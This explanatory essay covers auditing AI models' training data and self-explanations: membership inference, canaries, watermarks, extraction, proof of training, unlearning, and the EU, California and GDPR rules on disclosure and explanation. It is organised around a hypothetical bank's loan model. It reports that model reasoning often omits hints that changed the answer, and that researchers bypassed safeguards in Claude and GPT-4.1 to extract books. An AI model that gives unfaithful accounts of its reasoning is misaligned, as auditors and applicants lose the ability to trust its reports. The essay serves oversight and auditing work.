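The hint made a difference in about half of the cases, but the untrained model predicted a change in only 8.6% of all cases. Qwen3-8B's advantage over Llama is evidence of privileged access, though only after training and for short questions with a very obvious hint.

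Li and colleagues suggest that the same approach could teach models to summarise the training examples that influenced them. But correct answers to train on are hard to get. Researchers can measure a hint's effect by running the model once more without it, but to measure a training document's effect they must retrain the model without that document. Influence estimates take less compute, but a model trained on them would learn to reproduce their errors, and they perform poorly on facts that appear in many documents.

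If that problem were solved, a model's claim about its sources could serve as a quick prediction of what retraining would show. An auditor would have reason to trust it if someone had compared such predictions with real retraining on similar data. Li and colleagues write that users must check self-descriptions against more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

### What self-explanations are good for

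A self-explanation can give the auditor a hypothesis to test. If the loan model's reasoning mentions pharmacy payments, the auditor can delete them from the file and run the model again. If it mentions hospital records, the auditor can ask the bank for its training files. But what the reasoning mentions or omits proves little about what affected the answer. Young's test looked only at cases where a hint had changed the answer, so it doesn't show how often reasoning mentions something that made no difference. In about 30% of those cases, the judge found no acknowledgement of the hint.

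The reasons also give the applicant something to contest, whether or not the applicant has a legal right to an explanation. Suppose the model cites a missed payment in March and the applicant can show that the bank lost the transfer. The stated reason is then false, and the bank has to correct the file or defend the rating for other reasons. If the bank corrects the file and the model still writes "poor risk", the missed payment wasn't necessary for the rating, and the auditor should look for another cause.

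Explanations can also help an auditor notice context data. If an explanation includes a diagnosis that appears nowhere in the application, a search tool may have added the applicant's hospital file to the input. The auditor can check the saved input for the file. If it isn't there, the model may have inferred the diagnosis from the pharmacy payments or memorised the applicant's records during training.

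## Establishing whether data was used in training

Proof that the bank trained its model on a patient's file would not show that the file affected anyone's rating. If attribution decay occurs in language models, files with no measurable effect should become more common as training sets grow. Data can also influence a model without being in its training set. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, imagine a developer who removes every excerpt from the Harry Potter novels but keeps the Wikipedia articles, reviews and fan pages about them. The model can still describe the novels' plots because it trained on what people wrote about them. Authors have sued OpenAI and offered ChatGPT's summaries of their books as evidence, but Zhang and colleagues point out that a model could write such summaries without having trained on the books.

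### Membership inference step by step

Training on an item usually lowers the model's loss on it. Membership inference looks for this drop:

1. Measure the model's loss on the item.
2. Estimate what the loss would have been if the model had not trained on the item.
3. If the actual loss is lower than the estimate by more than a set margin, conclude that the item was in the training data.

The second step is necessary because some texts are easy for any model to predict. Suppose the loan model has an average loss of 0.9 per token on a hospital's standard consent form and 2.1 on a patient's file. If similar models that trained on neither have losses of 0.9 and 2.4, there is more evidence that the loan model trained on the file than on the form, even though its loss on the file is higher.

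In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) tried an early version of the test on classifiers built with commercial services from companies such as Google and Amazon. One dataset contained hospital discharge records, and they found that such models could reveal whose records were in the training data.

The most thorough way to carry out the second step is to train reference models, which have the same design as the model being investigated but learn from different random parts of the data. Some train on the item and others don't, so the investigator can see which losses are typical in each case. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* by training more than 4,000 models with up to about a billion weights each.

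Researchers often summarise the results as an AUC, the probability that the test gives a random training item a higher score than a random item from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5. When models of various sizes made one pass through a suitably large training set, as is common in pretraining, the AUC stayed below 0.7. The test's classification of an individual item could also change with the random seed. Repeated passes made detection easier. For one model, the AUC rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the tenth. If the bank made several passes through its fine-tuning data, that data should be easier to detect than text that its supplier used once.

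### Misleading successes

Reference models are too expensive for most investigators, so many tests use only the model under investigation. Some of these tests seemed to work well, with AUCs around 0.8. But as Hayes and colleagues explain, the training items came from before the model's cutoff date and the comparison items from after it, so the two groups also differed in topic and style. A rule that flags any article mentioning a recent event could separate them fairly well.

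*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Das and colleagues in which simple classifiers beat the best reported tests on several of these benchmarks without using the model, so they can't have detected any effect of training. When researchers drew the training and non-training data from the same source, most of the tests that take less compute did little better than guessing.

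Matching the dates may not be enough. Min-K%, a test that looks only at a text's least likely tokens, had an average AUC of 0.66 on *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark that matches training and non-training texts on quality, date and vocabulary. Banaei and colleagues also matched documents on how hard they were to predict beforehand, and Min-K% scored 0.527. The two studies used different models and texts, but the gap suggests that the test mostly measures how hard a text is to predict.

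### One document or a whole collection

Banaei and colleagues also ran the best controlled experiment so far. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of pretraining for OLMo 2 1B, an Allen Institute for AI model with about a billion weights. They took 7,814 pairs of documents, matched on source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one from each pair to insert into the training data. The institute's own run, with the same seed and otherwise the same data, showed how the model behaved without the insertions. An auditor would almost never have such a good comparison.

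The main results cover 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model, with each inserted document appearing once. In 85.4% of pairs, the inserted document gained more probability than its partner, so a single exposure has a detectable effect. But documents varied so much that this effect rarely showed whether a particular document had been in the training data. At a threshold that flagged 1% of the documents outside the training data, the test caught only 3.8% of those inside it. Allowing for the noise in each document's score raised this to 8.8%. Setting a separate threshold for each source helped most with short posts from question-and-answer sites, where the basic test caught 52%.

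Even with a 1% false positive rate, most of the documents a test flags can be ones that were not in the training data. Suppose an auditor tests 100,000 documents, of which 200 were in the training data. The basic test would correctly flag about eight of the 200 and wrongly flag 998 others.

Evidence accumulates much faster for a collection than for a single document. Thirteen matched pairs gave an 80% chance of detecting, at the 5% significance level, that the model had trained on the inserted documents. An auditor whose only reference was the model from before this stage of training would need 87 pairs. Repetition also made detection easier. The share of scientific papers detected at the 1% error rate rose from 6% with one copy to 41% with four and 79% with eight, though each figure for repeated papers comes from only about 100 pairs.

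These results depend on choosing the right documents for comparison. Training also raised the probability of papers that Banaei and colleagues never inserted, because the model had trained on similar papers. The log-probability of these papers rose by an average of 0.042 per token, and being in the training data added another 0.023. When they compared 13 papers from outside the training data with posts from question-and-answer sites, the test wrongly flagged the papers as training data in over 99.9% of trials. An auditor who compared hospital files with bank letters could make the same mistake if the model had trained on other medical text.

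Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that membership inference tests often flag items that only resemble training items. They describe how a company accused in court could use these false positives to discredit the auditor.

### Why a low loss is not proof

Zhang and colleagues argue that no membership inference test on ordinary data can prove that a commercial model trained on a particular item:

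1. To make a convincing accusation, the investigator must show that the test would rarely accuse a developer who had not used the item.
2. Measuring that false positive rate means training many models without the item, under otherwise identical conditions.
3. An outsider doesn't know the rest of the training data or the exact procedure, and couldn't afford to repeat the training anyway.
4. So an outsider can't show that the accusation is unlikely to be false.

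The error rate across many items for one model may differ from the error rate for one item across many models. This weakens one objection to the second premise, which is that the investigator could run the test on other items that were definitely not in the training data. Suppose half of all models trained without a certain file happen to have a low loss on it, while every comparison file has a high loss. The comparison suggests a false positive rate of zero, but the true rate for that file is 50%.

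Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, offer a partial answer. They score a set of comparison items and calculate

p = (1 + number of comparison items scoring at least as high as the suspect item) / (number of comparison items + 1)

If the suspect item outscores all 99 comparison items, the p-value is 1/100. This p-value is valid when the auditor picks the suspect item in the same way as the comparison items. Picking a file because it looks suspicious makes it invalid. Even a valid p-value gives an error rate across items picked in the same way, not for one particular file.

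Zhang and colleagues' argument therefore holds for outsiders who want to prove that a single document was used, but it is weaker when the developer cooperates or a court compels it to. The bank's fine-tuning may be small enough to repeat many times without the medical records, which would make the third premise false.

### Random strings and watermarks

A publisher can avoid the problem by planning ahead. Suppose it generates 1,000 random strings, picks one uniformly at random, and hides this "canary string" in the code of a web page, where only automated collectors are likely to read it. When a new model comes out, the publisher measures the model's loss on all 1,000 strings.

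If the model never trained on the chosen string, it has no reason to prefer that string to the other 999. The string is equally likely to end up anywhere in the ranking, so it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming first and a 1 in 100 chance of reaching the top ten. In general,

false positive rate ≤ k / N

where N is the number of strings and k is the lowest rank that the publisher will accept as evidence. Nobody needs to know anything about the training data, because the only randomness that matters is in the publisher's own choice. Two independent strings that both come first would be a one-in-a-million coincidence.

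The string has to be meaningless. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked the name "Harry Potter" at random from a list that also contained "Leo Osborne". A model that had never trained on the novels would still assign a higher probability to the version with Harry Potter, because he appears across the rest of the web. The false positive rate would then be far higher than the one calculated with the formula.

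Canary strings can't help a hospital whose records leaked before anyone added them, and a developer may filter them out. A string that appears only once may also affect the model too little to rank first. Even a successful test doesn't show where the developer got the page, because another website may have copied it along with the string.

Watermarks apply the same principle to readable text. A secret random key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens (words or parts of words), and a language model writes the text using green tokens slightly more often than it otherwise would. A model trained on enough of this text also starts to use green tokens more often. One passage that Zhang and colleagues discuss has 28 green tokens, when about nine would be expected by chance. The probability of getting that many by chance is about 7 in 100 trillion.

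### Dataset inference

Dataset inference tests whether a model was trained on a whole collection of data. It combines the weak membership scores of many examples and checks whether they differ from the scores of a comparison collection. The comparison collection must be one the model was not trained on but must otherwise resemble the suspect collection, and often no such collection exists.

*Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (Rossi, Marek and colleagues, 2026) uses random strings that many collections already contain, such as shortened web addresses, cryptocurrency wallet addresses, and the "hashes" that software uses as fingerprints for files. These strings can serve as canaries without anyone having to plant them. For each of 100 strings in a collection, Rossi and colleagues generated 127 new ones in the same format for comparison and ranked the real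 string among them. If the model hasn't trained on the collection, the ranks of the real strings should be spread evenly.

In tests on four open models with public training data, the method detected the training collection all 31 times and gave no false alarm in seven tests on other data. Seven tests are too few to establish a very low false-alarm rate. The new strings must also match the originals exactly, since even a difference in capital letters could cause false alarms.

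If the hospital gave its patients random reference numbers, an auditor could try the same test on the loan model. But the bank's lawful files might contain some of the same numbers, for instance in records of payments to the hospital, so the auditor would first have to exclude those.

### What extraction proves

The most persuasive evidence often comes from extraction, which means getting a model to reproduce memorised training data. If a model writes out a long passage of the hospital's files word for word, it almost certainly trained on that passage or a copy of it. If a model that had never trained on the passage gave each correct token a probability of one half, which is generous for most text, its chance of producing 50 correct tokens in a row would be about one in a quadrillion.

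*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) describes 50 tokens, or about 37 words, as the standard minimum for claiming extraction. Shorter matches are much less reliable. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues gave OLMo 2 32B the beginnings of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it correctly wrote the next ten tokens. It did so for about 7.5% of passages from its training data, and about a quarter as often for similar passages that were not in its training data.

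The amount of text that researchers can extract varies greatly between books and models. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 200 books and found that most models had not memorised most books. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost entirely, including *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. It could reproduce nearly all of the Harry Potter novel from just the first few words.

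Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried this on four commercial models in 2025. These are the largest shares of the same novel that they recovered in a single run, counting only near-exact passages of at least 100 words:

| Model | Share of the novel |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

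The researchers had to bypass safeguards in Claude and GPT-4.1 but not in the other two models, and they used different settings for each model, so the table does not rank them. Most of their experiments with other books recovered 10% or less of the text.

Some higher figures are unsafe to cite. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, which has interested people suing AI companies, reported that fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. Cooper, who helped develop rival measures, objects that this figure counts matches as short as five words, pooled over 100 attempts at each excerpt. The prompts also contained detailed summaries of the excerpts, so a model could sometimes have reassembled a phrase from words in the prompt. In 24 of the 243 results, the paper reported that a model had memorised 20% to 51% of a book, although no single attempt had matched more than 20 words in a row. Cooper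 accepts that the paper's longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are genuine extraction.

Extraction proves that the passage was in the training data and that the model memorised it, but not that the developer had the whole book, because the passage may have come from a website that quoted it. It also doesn't show that the passage affected any other output. The same reasoning applies when an image generator produces a near copy of a training picture.

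Failing to extract a text from a model is only weak evidence that the text was not in its training data. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that their test ranked as most likely to be training data for one model, and 713 of them were. None of these could realistically be extracted, since even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues found that for some books, a 50-token passage can count as memorised by Llama 3.1 70B even when the model's probability of generating it is as low as 10⁻²⁷. That is far above the probability for comparable text outside the training data, but too low for anyone to extract the passage by sampling.

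### Records and proof of training data

Good records could make most of these tests unnecessary. A data manifest lists every item in the training data, ideally with a hash of each so an auditor can detect any changes. A training log records which items the model trained on at each step.

Banaei and colleagues could run their experiment only because the Allen Institute for AI had published both the training data and a way to reconstruct its order. Before inserting documents meant to be new to the model, they searched 8.3 tebibytes (about nine trillion bytes) of training data for overlapping passages of at least 40 words and replaced 156 candidate documents. An auditor with similar access to the bank's data could search it directly for a hospital file.

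However, the bank writes its own manifest and could leave the hospital records out. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, use the term "proof of training data" for any procedure that lets a developer convince an outsider of which data produced a model's weights. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes a related procedure, called proof of learning:

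1. The developer saves checkpoints during training, along with a list of the data used between them and the state of the training software.
2. The verifier loads one checkpoint and trains it on the listed data.
3. If the result differs too much from the developer's next checkpoint, the verifier rejects the proof.

Checking every interval would mean repeating the whole training run, so a verifier may have to check only a sample. The verifier also has to tolerate small differences, because identical training can give slightly different results on different hardware. A bank could therefore hide a few files if their effect was smaller than the tolerance, or if they were used in an interval that the verifier didn't check.

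Choi and colleagues add two safeguards. The developer commits to the random seed in advance, which makes it harder to invent a convenient training history afterwards. The verifier can also use a model's tendency to fit data unusually well just after training on it. Banaei and colleagues found that this effect fades. Documents inserted early in their training run kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end. Saved checkpoints can therefore reveal that a document was used in training when the final model no longer shows this clearly.

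These procedures require the developer to reveal its weights, at least to a trusted third party, and companies may refuse in order to protect trade secrets. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) points out that Choi and colleagues' procedure doesn't work when the developer can't know all the data before training, as in reinforcement learning. It also lists verifying that a developer did not use a given dataset as an open problem.

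### Unlearning

That problem becomes urgent if a regulator orders the bank to remove the influence of the medical records. The bank might try machine unlearning, the technique GUDA uses to remove an artistic style, and then say that the records no longer affect the model.

Checking that a record's influence is gone is harder than showing that the model trained on it. One long extracted passage can prove that the record was in the training data, but no number of failed extraction attempts proves that its influence is gone. Membership inference doesn't help much either. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a trace of the record remains, and uses a test about as weak as the basic one in the OLMo experiment, detecting 3.8% of real traces and raising a false alarm 1% of the time when none remains. A negative result lowers the probability that a trace remains only to 49.3%.

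Unlearning may also hide information without removing it. Models trained as chatbots seldom continue a passage of training text when asked, but Cooper describes an experiment in which further fine-tuning made ChatGPT produce pieces of *New York Times* articles that it had learned earlier. After Banaei and colleagues gave their model the institute's standard training for following instructions, 89% of the average effect of the inserted documents remained. That training wasn't meant to remove anything, but the result shows that a model's behaviour can change a great deal while it keeps traces of old data.

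Unlearning succeeds if the resulting model matches one that never trained on the records. That model isn't available for comparison, which also makes membership inference unreliable. It might have learned from ordinary repayment histories to give low ratings to people with pharmacy payments, so unlearning hasn't necessarily failed if the bank's model still gives those ratings. If the bank's model stops giving them, the bank may have suppressed the pattern without removing the records' other effects.

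The most reliable remedy is to retrain without the records and let an outsider verify the new training run. The bank could do this only for its own fine-tuning, so the supplier would have to do the same for any hospital records in the pretraining data.

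## What audits and laws ask for, and which evidence answers

Legal demands on a company that uses AI can include removing the influence of certain records, showing whether the training data included them, showing whether the model contains a copy of them, and explaining why someone got a bad result. An auditor has to know which of these demands applies before asking the company for anything.

### Public summaries of training data

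The EU's AI Act and a California law both require developers to publish summaries of their training data. These summaries cover which data was included, regardless of its effect on the model. Under the AI Act, a company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must fill in a standard template. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025. According to the law firm Reed Smith, enforcement began on 2 August 2026.

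In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. These are the highest ranges on the form. OpenAI names only one dataset, Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In the field for the most relevant domain names crawled, it gives categories, such as legal and government resources. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) is similarly broad, with examples such as scientific text, social media posts and source code.

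A novelist could not find an individual book in either summary. She could look for her own web pages in Common Crawl, but OpenAI filters its public datasets before training, so finding them there wouldn't prove that OpenAI trained on them. Her website's logs might show visits from GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler, which would be evidence of collection but not of training. OpenAI might also have obtained the book through one of its private datasets, which it doesn't name.

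The summary is more useful on artificial data. OpenAI names GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 among the models that generated some of it. An auditor has good reason to want those names, because traits can pass from one model to another through text unrelated to those traits. But OpenAI also used specialised internal and third-party models that it doesn't identify.

Maynard, in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, compared 11 of these summaries. Six reported more than 10 trillion tokens of text, a band with no upper limit that includes both Google's Gemini 3 Pro and an open model with three billion weights. The answers about types of source varied more. The developers of Apertus-70B, for example, reported using only public datasets, which outsiders can search if they know which ones were used. The companies supplied all the answers themselves, and nobody has audited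 them. Maynard also reports that 38 organisations of creators and rightsholders have complained that the rules don't give them enough information to exercise their rights. The European Commission calls the template a "common minimal baseline" that also has to protect trade secrets.

California's law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI systems that the public can use. Section 3111 of the California Civil Code lists twelve items that developers must disclose, including the sources or owners of the training datasets, their approximate size, and whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information. A patient whose hospital records had leaked would learn, at most, that the data contained personal information, not whether it included their own records.

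OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is only a few short paragraphs long. It names no dataset and says that some of the data "may include personal information". It also says that OpenAI started collecting data in about 2018, while OpenAI's European summary dates the crawled data for GPT-6 Astra from about March 2013. Both statements could be true if OpenAI later acquired older material, but readers cannot check this.

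So little detail may not be enough. The legislature dropped an earlier requirement to describe each dataset and instead required a "high-level summary". But the law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup argues that a single summary of all the datasets may still conflict with the law's text and purpose.

xAI, which develops Grok, has sued to block the law. As Sokhansanj (2026) explains in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, the company argues that the law forces it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment, and to reveal trade secrets, in violation of the Fifth. California's attorney general replies that factual information for consumers is "classic commercial speech", as MLex reported in *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). American courts give such speech less protection.

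In March 2026, a district judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November. The duty to publish remains in effect. California's lawyers stress that the law calls only for high-level descriptions. That helps them answer the trade-secret claim, but it also means the novelist would gain little even if California won.

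Lawmakers could address her question directly by requiring developers to tell copyright holders whether their works were in the training data. In December 2025, OpenAI urged a California legislative panel not to require this, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025). To answer copyright holders, developers would need a searchable list of their training data, which would also help the bank's auditor. The existing laws probably wouldn't cover the bank's fine-tuning, because the bank uses the loan model internally and for a single purpose.

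### The right to an explanation

The applicant is more likely to want reasons. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025, in Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment had found her not creditworthy enough.

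The court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her personal data. Telling her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result might be enough, but sending her a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not.

A model's self-explanation could easily be intelligible, but the words "actually applied" mean it must also be true. Models often leave out things that affected their answers, so the bank shouldn't send the loan model's reasons to the applicant without testing them. The bank could delete the pharmacy payments from her file, rerun the model and report whether the rating changed. This test follows the court's suggestion and doesn't rely on the model's self-explanation.

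Overdetermination can make such a test misleading too. If irregular income and a missed payment would each have been enough for a poor rating, the bank could truthfully report that neither made a difference by itself. For a file with 20 facts, the bank would need 20 runs to test each fact and another 190 to test every pair, plus more to account for randomness in the model's answers. Those runs are a lot of work for one applicant, but far less than retraining the model.

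An influence score would be a poor answer to the same request because it estimates how much other borrowers' records contributed to the rating, while the applicant asked what the bank did with hers. It might also reveal those borrowers' data. If a company objects that an explanation would expose other people's data or trade secrets, the court requires it to give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. The bank's training files could therefore reach someone able to examine them.

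The GDPR also lets the applicant ask the bank whether it holds personal data about her, what it uses the data for and where the data came from. If the medical records include hers, this request is a much more direct way to raise the inclusion question than any public summary.

Article 86 of the AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation from whoever uses a high-risk system to make a decision. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness are high-risk. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for companies that use AI, points out that this right, unlike the GDPR one, applies even when a person makes the final decision. The loan model can't supply the full explanation because it has no information about whether the loan officer followed or overruled its rating. An influence score doesn't describe the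 officer's decision either.

It isn't clear whether applicants can use Article 86 yet. National Law Review reports that an amendment that took effect in July 2026 deferred the obligations for many high-risk systems, including those for credit assessment, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendment, lists eleven changes, none of them to Article 86. That suggests the right has applied since August 2026, but a bank could argue that a right tied to high-risk systems has to wait for the other rules about them. For now, the GDPR is the safer basis for a request.

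### When a model contains a copy

Copyright claims against AI companies can involve copies in the training data, in the model's weights, or in its outputs. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, note that defendants in the American training cases concede that their training data contains copies and argue that the copying is fair use, an exception to copyright. In 2025 two federal judges accepted that defence for language models, and another rejected it for a legal research tool.

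Courts have only recently considered whether the model itself is a copy. A German court ruled in November 2025 that ChatGPT incorporated a copy of song lyrics that had appeared in its outputs. A British court found the opposite for the image generator Stable Diffusion. American courts haven't decided the question. Lemley and Cooper expect them to find that a language model contains a copy of a work only if it is straightforward to extract the work from the model. They consider this the most likely outcome under current law but an unsatisfying policy. (Lemley has represented defendants in some of these cases, though by July 2026 he no longer had any clients.)

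By that standard, Llama 3.1 70B probably contains a copy of the first Harry Potter novel, which is easy to extract from it, but not copies of passages it memorised too weakly for anyone to extract.

Many cases will fall in between. Researchers recovered most of the same novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only by bypassing its safeguards. If a court decided that this was not straightforward, identical weights might count as a copy when anyone can download them, but not when a company keeps them behind a filter. Either way, a court would need an extraction test, because an influence score can't show whether a model can reproduce a work.

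### Does an unattributable output refute access?

An artist who claims under American law that a generated picture copies one of her paintings has to show that the similarity comes from copying and not from coincidence. Without direct evidence, claimants usually show that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are similar. Dai and Gifford suggest that attribution decay could defeat such claims. If leaving all of the artist's work out of the training data would not have changed the picture, they write, this "ostensibly provides a refutation of access". Companies could then avoid copyright restrictions by training on enough data.

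However, access means an opportunity to copy. A developer that put the painting in its training data had that opportunity, and its records can prove it, whether or not the painting affected any particular output. Dai and Gifford's test can't refute access. It measures the effect of removing a work from the training data, so a developer that relied on it would be admitting that it had used the painting.

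The developer could make a better argument from the same result. Copyright does not prohibit independent creation, so if the generator would have produced the picture without the painting, the developer could say that it didn't copy the painting. But the training data might still contain reproductions of the painting after the developer removed the artist's own files, and copying a reproduction also counts as copying the painting. To make the argument convincing, the developer would have to remove every version of the painting and show that the picture stayed the same.

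Dai and Gifford also propose guaranteeing unattributable outputs by generating pictures until one has a small enough counterfactual radius. This filter could fail for the works that people reproduce most. If a hundred artists in the training data had copied the same famous painting, removing any one artist's work might change nothing, so a near-perfect copy of the painting could have a small radius and pass. A court should therefore compare the output with the original work as well as check the radius.

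None of this affects a claim that assembling the training data infringed the artist's copyright, because any such infringement happened before the model produced any pictures.

### Paying creators by influence

Some people hope to pay creators according to how much their work influenced each output. Attribution decay makes this difficult. Suppose an image generator trained on the work of 1,000 illustrators earns $1 million a year. Removing any one illustrator's work wouldn't change its earnings, but removing everyone's would reduce them to zero. If payments depended on leave-one-out effects, every illustrator would get nothing.

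Shapley values would solve that problem, because they add up to the full amount. If the illustrators are interchangeable, each gets $1,000. But estimating Shapley values for a large model would take a lot of retraining or a questionable approximation. Shapley values also reward people for submitting the same work more than once. If two owners' documents are each enough to teach a model a fact, and one owner submits a second copy under another name, that owner's share rises from half to two thirds.

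Researchers usually test attribution methods by removing large amounts of influential data, as Dai and Gifford point out, so good test results don't show that a method works for one artist. A generator's owner could instead pay larger groups, such as genres, but each genre would need its own rule for dividing the money.

The simplest alternative is to pay a fee for every work included in the training data. The developer would have to list the works honestly but wouldn't need to estimate their influence. But an obscure sketch would earn as much as a picture that shaped thousands of outputs. A contract could add a bonus for outputs that clearly depend on one creator, but it would have to specify the attribution method in advance, because different methods would often favour different people.

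### Intelligence agencies and personal data

Executive Order 12333 and related guidelines restrict what American intelligence agencies may do with information about Americans once they have "collected" it, which generally means received it. In *The Collection Fallacy*, Feldman considers whether an agency that acquires a commercial model has collected the personal data in the model's training set.

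Under interim guidance from November 2024, this depends on the facts. But acquiring a model is not in itself collection if the agency can't access the training data "in its original form", either directly or by reverse-engineering the model. Feldman considers this sensible.

Like Lemley and Cooper's standard, this makes the answer depend partly on what someone can extract from the model. An overseer could run extraction tests, although a failed attempt proves little. Further fine-tuning after the agency acquires the model can also change the answer, because it can make the model reproduce training text that it did not reproduce before, so an agency that modifies a model should test it again.

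Stricter rules apply when an agency fine-tunes a model on information it has collected about Americans. The agency must then follow the guidelines on retention, searches and sharing that the government wrote for databases. The Defense Department, for example, may keep unevaluated information about Americans for no more than five years. Feldman argues that if the department later has to delete a single document from the fine-tuning data, it might have to discard the whole model, because nobody can reliably remove one document's influence without full retraining. The guidance also suggests that prompting the fine-tuned model can count as a search of its fine-tuning data.

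Feldman expects these rules to push cautious agencies towards commercial models they can't inspect. He proposes exempting models shown not to reveal personal information, on the principle that "Compliance should attach to what the user sees".

That principle would keep the records confidential but wouldn't restrict their use. A model fine-tuned on records that an agency had no right to keep might learn to flag people who make certain payments. It could do this without revealing a record, so neither an extraction test nor an output filter would detect the problem. The bank's auditor worries about the same kind of harm.

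Feldman's concern about commercial models is stronger. An overseer can search an agency's own fine-tuning data, compare it with the training log and have the agency retrain the model without the disputed records. For a commercial model, these checks all depend on the supplier. The current rules therefore discourage the kind of development that an overseer could check most thoroughly.

A third option is to leave the model unchanged and let it search a separate database. The agency can then log which records the model read and delete a record when its time limit expires. Feldman notes that existing rules fit this arrangement better, but that it can be slower and may perform worse than a fine-tuned model.

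### What the auditor would ask the bank for

The legal demands call for different evidence and different kinds of access:

| Question | Where it arises | Best evidence | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the data in the training set? | Training data summaries, copyright claims about training | A verified list of the data, or a long extracted passage | The developer's files, or permission to run many prompts |
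| Does the model contain a copy? | Copyright claims about the model, Executive Order 12333 | Extraction tests | Prompts, and preferably the weights |
| Did the training data change this output? | Payment by influence, disputes over harm | Retraining without the data | The data, the training recipe and enough computing power |
| What in the person's file changed the result? | The GDPR, Article 86 | Editing the file and rerunning the model | The saved input and the same version of the model |
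| Did the model read other files while answering? | The GDPR, audits | The complete saved input | The company's logs |

The bank's auditor should start with evidence that is cheap and conclusive, and pay for retraining only if it could affect the result of the audit:

1. The complete saved input for the disputed rating, along with the search tool's logs, would show whether the model read the applicant's hospital file. If it did, the auditor can edit the file and rerun the model to see whether it mattered.
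2. The bank's fine-tuning data, with a log and a hash of every item, would show whether the medical records were in it. The auditor should also ask about health scores computed from the records and any artificial data from models trained on them. If the bank's list might be incomplete, repeating part of the training from saved checkpoints would help to check it.
3. The supplier's records, or a search of its pretraining data, would show whether a leaked hospital database was in there. If the supplier refuses, a long extracted passage could still prove that the model had seen the text, and tests on a whole collection could provide weaker evidence.
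4. The model's full reasoning and its stated reasons would suggest what to test next. They wouldn't establish what caused the rating.
5. Reruns with parts of the application changed would show which facts about the applicant affected the rating.
6. Influence estimates, made with a method agreed beforehand, could suggest which groups of training records to remove first.
7. Fine-tuning the model again without those groups, several times with different seeds, would show how much difference they made.

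Suppose the auditor gets everything from the bank but nothing from the supplier. The saved input contains no hospital file. The fine-tuning data does include the column of medical data. Deleting the pharmacy payments from the application changes the rating, so the model relied on them. The bank then fine-tunes the model 20 times for each of four versions of its data. In some versions it leaves out the medical column, the repayment histories of borrowers with pharmacy payments, or both:

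| Data used for fine-tuning | Average probability of "poor risk" |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.70 |
| Without the medical column | 0.69 |
| Without those repayment histories | 0.70 |
| Without either | 0.45 |

If the probability varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.03, the difference of 0.01 in the second row is about one standard error. The column might have had no effect by itself, or an effect of up to about 0.03, which would still leave "poor risk" as the more probable rating. But the last row shows that the rating depended on having at least one of the two sources, that the column would have been enough, and that whatever the supplier used in pretraining wasn't enough without them.

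The auditor can therefore report that the bank trained its model on medical records it had no right to use, and that the applicant would probably have received the same rating without them. A rule against using the records would make the bank liable regardless of the rating. If the applicant has to prove that the bank denied her the loan because of the records, she will probably lose, unless the court accepts a source as a cause when that source alone would have been enough to produce the rating.
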